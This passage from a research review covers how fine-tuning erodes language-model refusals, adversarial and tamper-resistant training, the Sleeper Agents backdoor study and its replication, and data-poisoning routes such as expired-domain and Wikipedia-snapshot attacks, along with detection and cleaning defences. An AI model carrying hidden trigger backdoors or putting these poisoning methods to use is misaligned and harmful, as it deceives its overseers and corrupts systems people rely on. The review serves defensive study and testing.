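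Other studies also find that harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), LoRA fine-tuning on mathematics problems substantially weakened refusals in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, though less than harmful training data did. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) extends the finding to models that take sound as input. In *TamperBench* (2026), Hossain, Kowal and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models, including the Qwen3 family from 2025, and found that harmless fine-tuning could make answers more harmful with little loss of ability. Guo and colleagues leave open whether the largest current models are as fragile.

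### Why refusals are easy to lose

One explanation is that the gradients conflict. A batch of harmless examples can make refusals less likely if its gradient points against the gradient of the loss on refusals, just as a clean trigger batch does damage in accumulative poisoning. Conflict affects the size of the damage, but avoiding it isn't enough to prevent the damage. When Guo and colleagues chose the 100 examples that conflicted least, attack success on the standard Llama model was still 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples. A second way of ranking the examples gave 66.7%, and on the version with 10,000 safety examples it did worse than random choice.

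Guo and colleagues instead emphasize curvature, this time with respect to the weights. They estimate it with the Fisher matrix

F = average of g gᵀ

where g is the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal, and the largest eigenvalue of F gives the curvature in the sharpest direction. Safety training had made this value about a hundred times smaller in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then raised it 11.2-fold in part of the last layer. The same measurement for science questions rose only 1.2-fold.

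This rise in F may be partly a symptom of the model refusing less. A model that is almost certain to refuse has a tiny gradient for refusals. Once it stops refusing, for whatever reason, that gradient grows and F rises with it. They also copied the last layer's activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. But the output depends almost directly on those activations, so copying them would have nearly this effect wherever the damage had occurred.

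In the recovery experiments, ten safety examples were enough to bring attack success back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Starting each answer with an apology lowered attack success from 59.6% to 2.1% on the Llama version with 10,000 safety examples. The fine-tuned models evidently still recognized harmful requests but no longer acted on that recognition. The audio study also found that fine-tuning suppressed refusals but left the detection of harmful requests intact.

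A developer who tests refusals again after fine-tuning can therefore restore them easily, but preventing the loss is harder. Guo and colleagues tried a form of sharpness-aware minimization, which had done little against the curvature poison for image classifiers because that poison works through the input. Here the damage is in the weights, and the method lowered the attack success rate against Qwen from 63.6% to 32.7% after fine-tuning on 100 examples. After 5,000 examples it no longer helped. RefusalGuard, a fine-tuning method designed to preserve refusals, preserved them much better than LoRA, but it can reduce performance somewhat. In a test with harmful training data, Qwen2.5-7B scored 63.5% on mathematics problems with RefusalGuard and 72.5% with LoRA.

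### Adversarial training with found prompts

Adversarial training can also teach a model to refuse requests that an attacker has disguised. Mazeika and colleagues introduced a version called R2D2 in 2024. Each training example pairs a harmful request x with a safe refusal y and a harmful answer ŷ, and training proceeds as follows:

1. Hold the weights fixed and search for added text that makes the model more likely to give ŷ.
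2. Update the weights so that the model becomes more likely to give y, and less likely to give ŷ, in response to the altered request.
3. Train on ordinary conversations as well, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.

Here the attacker wants a particular answer, ŷ, so the search lowers the loss on ŷ. An attack on an image classifier usually raises the loss on the correct output instead, because its goal is to cause any error.

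Searching for adversarial examples takes a great deal of computation. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) counted 2,565 forward passes and five backward passes for a single example.

R2D2 also trained the model to associate commands with harm, because most of the harmful requests in its training data were commands. The model refused "Tell me a story" but answered some harmful requests phrased in another style. Standard tests of usefulness missed this because they left out the chat template, the formatting that marks a conversation between a user and the model. Without the template, the model rarely refused and seemed as useful as before. Its resistance had been measured with the template, so the two results don't describe the model under the same conditions, as a user would encounter it.

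### Attacks on embeddings and activations

Continuous adversarial training avoids the search through text. Before a language model processes a token, it converts the token into an embedding, a list of numbers. These numbers can change by any amount, so the developer can attack them much as PGD attacks pixels. Xhonneux and colleagues add a small vector δᵢ to each token's embedding and take ten gradient steps to make the harmful answer likelier. They limit the size of δᵢ to between 5% and 10% of the average embedding size, depending on the model. The weights are then updated to lower

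−log P(y | x + δ) + log P(ŷ | x + δ) − log P(u | v)

where v is an ordinary request and u a helpful answer to it. The three terms reward refusals, penalize harmful answers and preserve usefulness.

Resistance to altered embeddings carried over to real prompts, even though the embeddings need not match any real text. On the language model Zephyr, an attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the request succeeded 10% of the time after continuous training and 40% after R2D2. In a test on Gemma, the same fine-tuning without attacks did not increase resistance, so the gain came from training on the attacks. Continuous training took 20 passes through the model for each adversarial example, compared with 2,570 for R2D2, and a whole training run took at least 299 times less computation. The evidence on resistance is limited, however, since Xhonneux and colleagues tested only 40 harmful requests.

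Continuous training also caused less over-refusal than R2D2. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless requests in the style of the harmful ones used in training and gave them to the models with the chat template. The continuously trained Zephyr refused far fewer than the R2D2 version.

Latent adversarial training applies the same idea deeper in the network. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, use PGD to alter the activations at four layers, within a separate L2 budget for each. They expected this to work better because activations represent more abstract features than embeddings do. They compared ordinary refusal training on Llama-3-8B with a version that added attacks on both embeddings and activations:

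| Measure | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU score | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Attack success, plain request | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack success, request rewritten by another model | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attack success, answer begun by the attacker | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Attack success, optimized added text | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |

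Refusal training alone produced much of the improvement, but it made the model easier to attack with rewritten requests. Adding the attacks during training further lowered their success rate in every test where refusal training had not already reduced it to zero, but it also lowered the model's MMLU score by 2.6 points. The judge counted some failed attacks as successes, perhaps a majority in some cases, so the true rates may be lower.

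*Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) describes ReFAT, a training method whose attacks target the feature inside the model that produces refusals. After this training, models refused at most 0.1% of MMLU questions. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reduces the computation needed for latent adversarial training, but it tests resistance only in language models used as classifiers.

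### What adversarial training misses

Latent adversarial training, which trains a model to resist altered activations, does not protect it against every attack on them. Abbas and Petrova (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, tested Llama-2-7B with an attack that removes the direction in the model's activations associated with refusing. The training made the model more resistant when they calculated that direction from another model, but less resistant when they calculated it from the trained model itself. The training had concentrated refusals in fewer directions, so removing the direction calculated from the trained model did more damage.

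Hu and colleagues also point out that adversarially trained models can resist a complicated optimized attack but fail when someone translates a request or puts it in the past tense. Training covers prompts close to those in the dataset, and a reworded prompt can be far from all of them. Their method starts with a harmful answer, uses a diffusion language model to generate prompts likely to produce it, and then applies continuous adversarial training to those prompts. Much of the recent progress in image classifiers came from generated images, and generated prompts could help language models in a similar way.

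They also prove a bound. If the loss under attack never exceeds M in size, and the generated prompts differ from real ones by at most ε in total variation (the largest difference in the probability the two give to any set of prompts), then

|risk on real prompts − risk on generated prompts| ≤ 2Mε

A better generator gives a better estimate of the true risk. With M = 5 and ε = 0.1, the estimated and true risks can differ by at most 1, but in practice nobody knows ε for the prompts that real attackers will write. Hu and colleagues report considerably better resistance on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B than earlier methods gave.

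Many language model defences that did well in earlier tests failed against attacks designed specifically for them, as had happened with image classifiers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that such attacks bypassed defences against both disguised harmful requests and planted instructions.

### Safeguards meant to survive further training

Anyone with an open-weight model can train its refusals away on purpose. Tamper-resistant training tries to prevent this by simulating the attacker's fine-tuning while the developer still controls the model. In outline, a method such as TAR looks for weights θ that minimize

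L_useful(θ) + λ · E[ L_refuse(A(θ)) ]

where L_useful and L_refuse are the losses on ordinary tasks and on refusals, A(θ) are the weights after a simulated attack, E averages over different attacks, and λ sets the balance between usefulness and resistance. The image defence that trains against simulated poison works on a similar principle.

Developers of defences against hostile fine-tuning have reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. A 2025 review by Casper and colleagues found that outside testers had confirmed resistance to several hundred steps at most.

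Hossain and colleagues tested the defences more systematically. For each pair of model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, an attack could produce a model that answers everything but is no longer capable enough to be dangerous. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly a model answered harmful requests.

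All 21 models had harmfulness scores above 0.74 under their most effective attacks. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B with defenses intended to make them more resistant, including ReFAT and latent adversarial training. These two defenses did not reduce harmfulness after tampering to any useful extent, so resistance to hostile prompts gave little protection against hostile training. TAR lowered the highest harmfulness score from 0.88 to 0.76, but the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, and some came from answers in the wrong format.

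Hossain and colleagues also tested seven defences on three models and found none that withstood all the attacks while keeping the model useful. They had used each defence's published settings, so they then tuned two of the defences. Against a much weaker attack, tuning one of them, Booster, lowered Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. At full strength, the attack still raised the score to at least 0.82 in every configuration. These defences may therefore limit light tampering, but someone willing to train longer can overcome them. Larger models were no safer after harmful fine-tuning with LoRA, as Llama-3-70B scored 0.93 and its 8B counterpart 0.83.

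The tests are mostly independent of the defences' developers, although Stephen Casper worked on both TamperBench and latent adversarial training.

Refusal training teaches a model not to share dangerous knowledge but leaves that knowledge in the model. If the developer instead filters the relevant texts out of the pretraining data, a later attacker has no hidden knowledge to recover and has to teach the model the subject from new data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) applies this method to biological information that could be misused, and reports that the filtered models resisted more hostile fine-tuning than earlier studies had tested. TamperBench covers only defences based on refusals, and no independent test of the filtered models appears to have been published. Filtering also can't protect against information that a user supplies in the prompt, and it suits only dangers that depend on specialist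 knowledge, so it wouldn't stop a model from writing insulting messages.

### The Sleeper Agents result

Further training can also fail to remove a harmful behaviour. In the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models. One model behaved normally unless the prompt began with a particular tag, which made it repeat a hostile phrase instead of answering. Another behaved harmfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024. The backdoors survived training on good answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training.

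According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught backdoored models to recognize their triggers more precisely, which hid the backdoors better. Suppose a model misbehaves on every prompt that contains the true trigger and on 20% of prompts that contain something similar. A developer who doesn't know the trigger will mainly find prompts of the similar kind and train the model to behave well on them. The 20% may fall to zero while the true trigger still works every time, and the developer will then find nothing wrong when testing the model. Adversarially trained image classifiers can also learn backdoors more readily, but that seems to be because they have fewer other features to use.

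Sheshadri and colleagues argue that latent adversarial training solves this problem, because attacks on activations can produce the bad behaviour without the trigger. They report that this training made backdoor removal much more effective in their own tests, which used different backdoors.

*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication on Llama models, found that whether a backdoor survives later training depends heavily on details. The researchers planted the hostile-phrase backdoor in five models, then tried to remove it by training on either ordinary helpful answers or helpful answers written in the style of a pirate. In some models they had planted the backdoor with "distilled reasoning", meaning that a model reasoned before writing the normal training answers, and the researchers then deleted the reasoning.

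| Model | How they planted the backdoor | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Distilled reasoning, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No distilled reasoning, Adam | Still present | Gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Distilled reasoning, SOAP | Still present | Gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled reasoning, Adam | Still present | Mostly gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No distilled reasoning, Adam | Still present | Still present |

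Hubinger and colleagues found that distilled reasoning made a backdoor more durable, but in this replication it made the backdoor less durable. The most durable backdoor was in a small model that had received the least backdoor training of the five models. In other replications with small models, the backdoor was easy to remove.

Training on pirate-style answers probably worked because the new style spread to every prompt, including those with the trigger. But it only suppressed the backdoor, which came back when the researchers trained the model to speak normally again. In some runs with ordinary answers, the backdoor disappeared and then returned as the same training continued. The successful training also noticeably reduced the models' general abilities.

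The replication weakens the general claim that backdoors survive safety training, and its researchers now think durable backdoors are harder to plant than the original paper suggested. They did not try adversarial training, so they did not test the finding that it can teach a model to hide a backdoor.

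## How practical are these attacks, and how can they be caught?

An attack that works in an experiment may need more access than a real attacker can get. In the earlier sections, researchers gave their attackers anything from a few training examples to the whole training set. In the table, "outside a simulation" means on a model or service that someone else had released, even if researchers carried out the attack and nobody was harmed.

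| Attack | Access | Knowledge of the model | What it harms | Shown outside a simulation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature poison | About 40% of the training images or more | None, since a substitute will do | Resistance to small changes and noise | No |
| Stability attack | Nearly all the training images | None, since a substitute will do | Robust accuracy after adversarial training | No |
| Targeted poisoning | About 1% of the training images | Architecture and training method | The answer for one chosen input | No |
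| Backdoor | About 1% of the images, or a few hundred documents | None for simple triggers | Answers to inputs with the trigger | Yes, through a commercial fine-tuning service |
| Accumulative poisoning | Many updates and one later batch | Current weights and the honest updates | Accuracy after that batch | No |
| Robustness unhardening | Updates from one or more participants | Current weights | Robust accuracy | No |
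| Hostile fine-tuning | The finished weights | Complete | Refusals | Yes, on published language models |

Attacks that weaken a model in general need access to a much larger share of the training data than attacks that plant a backdoor or change one answer. A dataset supplier has that much access, but most outsiders do not. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists open datasets, web scraping and outside data vendors as ways for poisoned data to enter a training set. INSS (2026), an Israeli institute for security studies, also covers insiders, crowdsourced labelling and platforms that share trained models.

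### Poisoning datasets collected from the web

LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million captioned images, is distributed as a list of web addresses and captions, so each developer has to download the images themselves. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found that some of the web domains on the list had expired. Anyone who buys one of these domains can replace its images for everyone who downloads them later. They call this split-view poisoning, because the developer receives different images from the ones the dataset's maintainer saw.

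At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year. To find out whether people still downloaded such datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought expired domains listed in ten of them and logged the requests without serving any images. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

They also replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. In a similar test, the attack made a content filter flag a chosen image as unsuitable more than 90% of the time.

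Expired domains would not give an attacker enough images to weaken a model's resistance in general, though. The stability attack had no real effect when 80% of the images were clean, and expired domains held only 0.71% of the images in LAION-400M and 6.48% of those in PubFig, the oldest dataset in the study.

Wikipedia is open to a different attack. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train models on snapshots of the site, which Wikipedia makes on the 1st and 20th of each month. Each snapshot copies articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit a page just before it is copied. The false text then stays in the snapshot even after someone removes it from the live page.

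### A backdoor from 250 documents

Larger language models train on more text, so a fixed number of poisoned documents makes up a smaller share of their data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters to test whether this protects larger models. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens.

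With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were not enough. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. An attacker could plausibly place that many, since Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that edits to Wikipedia could poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a common training dataset.

During fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how often the trigger worked. They found the same pattern with GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

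These results do not show a general loss of resistance. The Llama model still refused harmful requests when the trigger was missing or when a similar phrase replaced it, and the researchers did not test whether disguised requests without the trigger had become more likely to fool it. Backdoored image classifiers were somewhat easier to fool in tests by He and colleagues, but those tests covered only one architecture.

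A trigger probably needs so few examples because it appears nowhere else in the training data, so no clean example counteracts it. The fragile features that a stability attack strengthens also appear in ordinary images, and every clean image gives the model evidence of their normal strength. So there is no reason to expect 250 poisoned examples to lower a large model's robust accuracy.

The backdoor was also mild. It made the model produce gibberish, which the researchers said is unlikely to pose a significant risk in the most advanced models (Fortune, 2025). They did not test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

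### How many participants can an attacker control?

*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* argues that many experiments assume too many malicious clients. Breaking into thousands of devices is expensive, the server chooses clients at random, and in practice attackers cannot scale up their updates. The single-update attack of Kim and colleagues relied on scaling its update by a factor of 40. *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) is an earlier critique of research on poisoning in production systems.

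If an attacker controls 10 of 10,000 phones and the server picks 100 for each round, about nine rounds in ten will include none of the attacker's phones, and in most of the others the attacker will supply one update out of 100. But if 20 hospitals train a model together, one compromised hospital makes up 5% of the participants and may take part in every round.

*XFED* takes the opposite view for large systems, arguing that malware can silently infect many real devices. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, similarly argue that because a few suppliers make most industrial sensors, an attacker who finds one vulnerability can use it on many devices with little extra effort. Both arguments are plausible, but they are about what an attacker could do and do not count compromised participants in a real training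 system.

### Documented incidents

To look for signs that someone had already used split-view poisoning, Carlini and colleagues searched for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. They found one in CC3M, a dataset of about three million images, and none in LAION-400M. The new owner of the CC3M domain returned an advertisement for every request. In a talk, Carlini (2023) counted about 6,000 papers on adversarial machine learning but "almost no 'real' attacks".

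More recent reports cover data poisoning in general. The OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, describes a covert trade in inserting false data and backdoors into large models. The entry is a machine-written summary and gives no measurement of resistance. INSS also has a section on prominent real-world cases of poisoning.

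No public report appears to document an attacker making a working model easier to fool while keeping it accurate. This is weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because a victim who measured only accuracy would probably not notice one.

### Why monitoring accuracy misses the damage

Clean accuracy depends only on the model's answers to unaltered test inputs, so it stays the same if poisoning moves the decision boundary closer to those inputs but not past any of them. The stability attack even raised clean accuracy.

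Cruder poisoning is easier to notice. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared two attacks on simple classifiers. Mislabeling 20% of the MNIST training images lowered the accuracy of logistic regression from 90.1% to 83.0%. Planting a backdoor in 20% of the images instead left accuracy at 89.8%, but the trigger worked 98.8% of the time.

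Average robust accuracy can also miss an attack on a single input. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* that such attacks leave no trace in the overall distribution of the data. The researchers use a clean model to predict which test inputs are easiest to poison, so that a developer can protect those first.

### A testing routine

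The experiments described so far suggest a practical way to look for lost resistance:

1. Keep a test set from a source that the supplier of the training data cannot influence. If the test images are poisoned too, a fragile model can appear resistant.
2. At every saved checkpoint, measure clean accuracy, accuracy under PGD at several test budgets, and accuracy on images with random noise.
3. Before release and after any fine-tuning, run AutoAttack and check for gradient masking.
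4. Train a comparison model on trusted data with the same method, and measure it in the same way.
5. Record which data and updates went into each checkpoint, so that it is possible to find the cause of a decline and return to an earlier version.

The test budgets have to suit the model. An ordinarily trained network fails almost completely at 8/255 anyway, so a budget such as 1/255 is more informative. Testing with random noise, which requires no attack, also exposed the curvature poison.

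Small differences may be due to chance. With 1,000 test images and robust accuracy near 50%, a measurement can easily be three points too high or too low. Even a real decline may not be due to poisoning, since robust overfitting can cause one when the training data is clean. The comparison model helps separate these causes if both models train for the same time.

The two models also need training sets of the same size. In the stability attack, a network trained on the whole poisoned dataset had about the same robust accuracy as one trained on a fifth as many clean images. A developer who compared those two might conclude that the poisoned dataset was safe. Training a third model on a random sample of the suspect data, as small as the clean set, would give a fairer comparison.

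Testing every checkpoint takes a lot of computation, so a faster first check can be useful. Talluri describes the Robustness Diagnostic Index, which measures how well a model separates the classes in its internal features and runs about 30 times faster than PGD. In Talluri's tests, the index's rankings had a Kendall correlation of at least 0.81 with AutoAttack's, so the two ordered at least nine in ten pairs of models the same way. The index has only been validated on convolutional networks, so it is better for choosing which checkpoints to attack first than for replacing the attack.

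These tests do not measure resistance to a harmful training batch. A developer whose model keeps learning can train a copy on each new batch first and reject the batch if the copy's accuracy on trusted data drops sharply. For a language model, the equivalent of the robustness test is repeating the attacks on its refusals after every round of fine-tuning.

### Keeping records of where data came from

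Split-view poisoning works because developers don't check that the images they download are the same ones the maintainer saw. Carlini and colleagues recommend publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code computed from the file that changes if any part of it does. The developer recomputes the hash after downloading and rejects any image that doesn't match. The maintainers of six datasets in the study adopted this recommendation. To protect snapshots of Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggest copying articles in random order or waiting long enough for volunteers to undo malicious edits.

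Hash checks also reject images that have changed harmlessly, such as those a website has resized. By August 2022, about 183 million of the 408 million images in LAION-400M had changed noticeably since the dataset's release. Carlini and colleagues examined a few thousand of the domains involved and found none that looked malicious. A strict check would therefore have discarded at least 45% of the dataset, mostly for no security benefit.

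A matching hash proves only that the file is the one the maintainer recorded. If the maintainer is the attacker, or poisoned images were already online when the maintainer built the list, the poisoned files will match their hashes. The developer also needs to record who supplied each part of the data and when, so she can compare models trained with and without one supplier's contribution.

### How well does data cleaning work?

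People are poor at spotting subtle poison. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a test in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of the images that attackers had altered without changing the labels. Their own method starts from a few images that experts have carefully checked, normally 20 clean and two poisoned. It then estimates the probability that any other training image x is poisoned:

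p(x) = Σⱼ exp(τ · sⱼ) · gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ · sⱼ)

Here sⱼ is the similarity between x and checked image j, measured on the internal features of a separate network. The label gⱼ is 1 if image j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and τ controls how much more the closest images count. Suppose τ is 10, and x has a similarity of 0.9 to both poisoned images and 0.5 to all 20 clean ones. Then p(x) is about 0.85, and SAGE removes the image because p(x) is above 0.5.

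Han and colleagues tested SAGE and several older filters on CIFAR-10. These are the results against gradient matching, with 500 poisoned images and a poison budget of 16/255:

| Filter | Poisoned images found | All images removed | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 95% | 94.9% |
| SAGE | 480 | 897 | 5% | 89.9% |
| Deep k-NN | 39 | 225 | 10% | 90.1% |
| Meta-Sift | 51 | 1,000 | 40% | 89.5% |
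| EPIC | 60 | 20,174 | 5% | 87.9% |

SAGE found far more of the poisoned images than the other filters did. That count is better evidence than the attack success rates, which are harder to interpret. Deep k-NN left 461 of the 500 poisoned images in place, yet attack success fell from 95% to 10%. Clean accuracy also fell by almost five points, although the filter had removed less than half a percent of the data. The models with and without a filter may therefore have been trained differently, which would make all the filters look more effective than they are.

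SAGE did less well against backdoors. It lowered the success rate of Narcissus from 91% to 13%, but that of Wicked-Blended only from 94% to 46%. FLARE, a competing filter, lowered Wicked-Blended's success rate to 10% but left the classifier only 46% accurate on clean inputs.

These tests covered targeted attacks and backdoors, not a general loss of robust accuracy. Such filters are poorly suited to the stability attack, because removing the poison would remove nearly the whole dataset. Even when only part of the data was poisoned, keeping the altered images was more useful than removing them. Replacing them with clean originals would be better still. Otherwise, a developer can train with a larger defence budget or, against the curvature poison, lower the curvature of the loss. False updates bypass data filters, so a server has to rely on robust aggregation and clipping.

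Cleaning can also fail against attacks designed to avoid it. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues studied regression models, which predict numbers such as the wear on an engine, and found that some defences left the model less accurate than no defence. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, report an attack on language models that still worked after each of 11 ways of cleaning the data, including having another model paraphrase every example. They recommend auditing the trained model as well.

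### What official guidance asks for

Official documents cover poisoning and evasion, but they do not include a specific test for poisoning that makes evasion easier. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, which is voluntary, describes attacks and mitigations for both. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act calls for high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of robustness and cybersecurity, including measures against data poisoning and adversarial examples where appropriate. The article does not specify a test budget or a minimum robust accuracy.

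Developers therefore have to choose their own tests and thresholds. Talluri cites work by Panfili and colleagues that relates Article 15 to machine learning terminology and identifies legal difficulties in turning the article into standards. Talluri's testing software links its results to the Act and to NIST's AI risk management framework, but he devised this mapping himself, and it does not show that a model complies with either.
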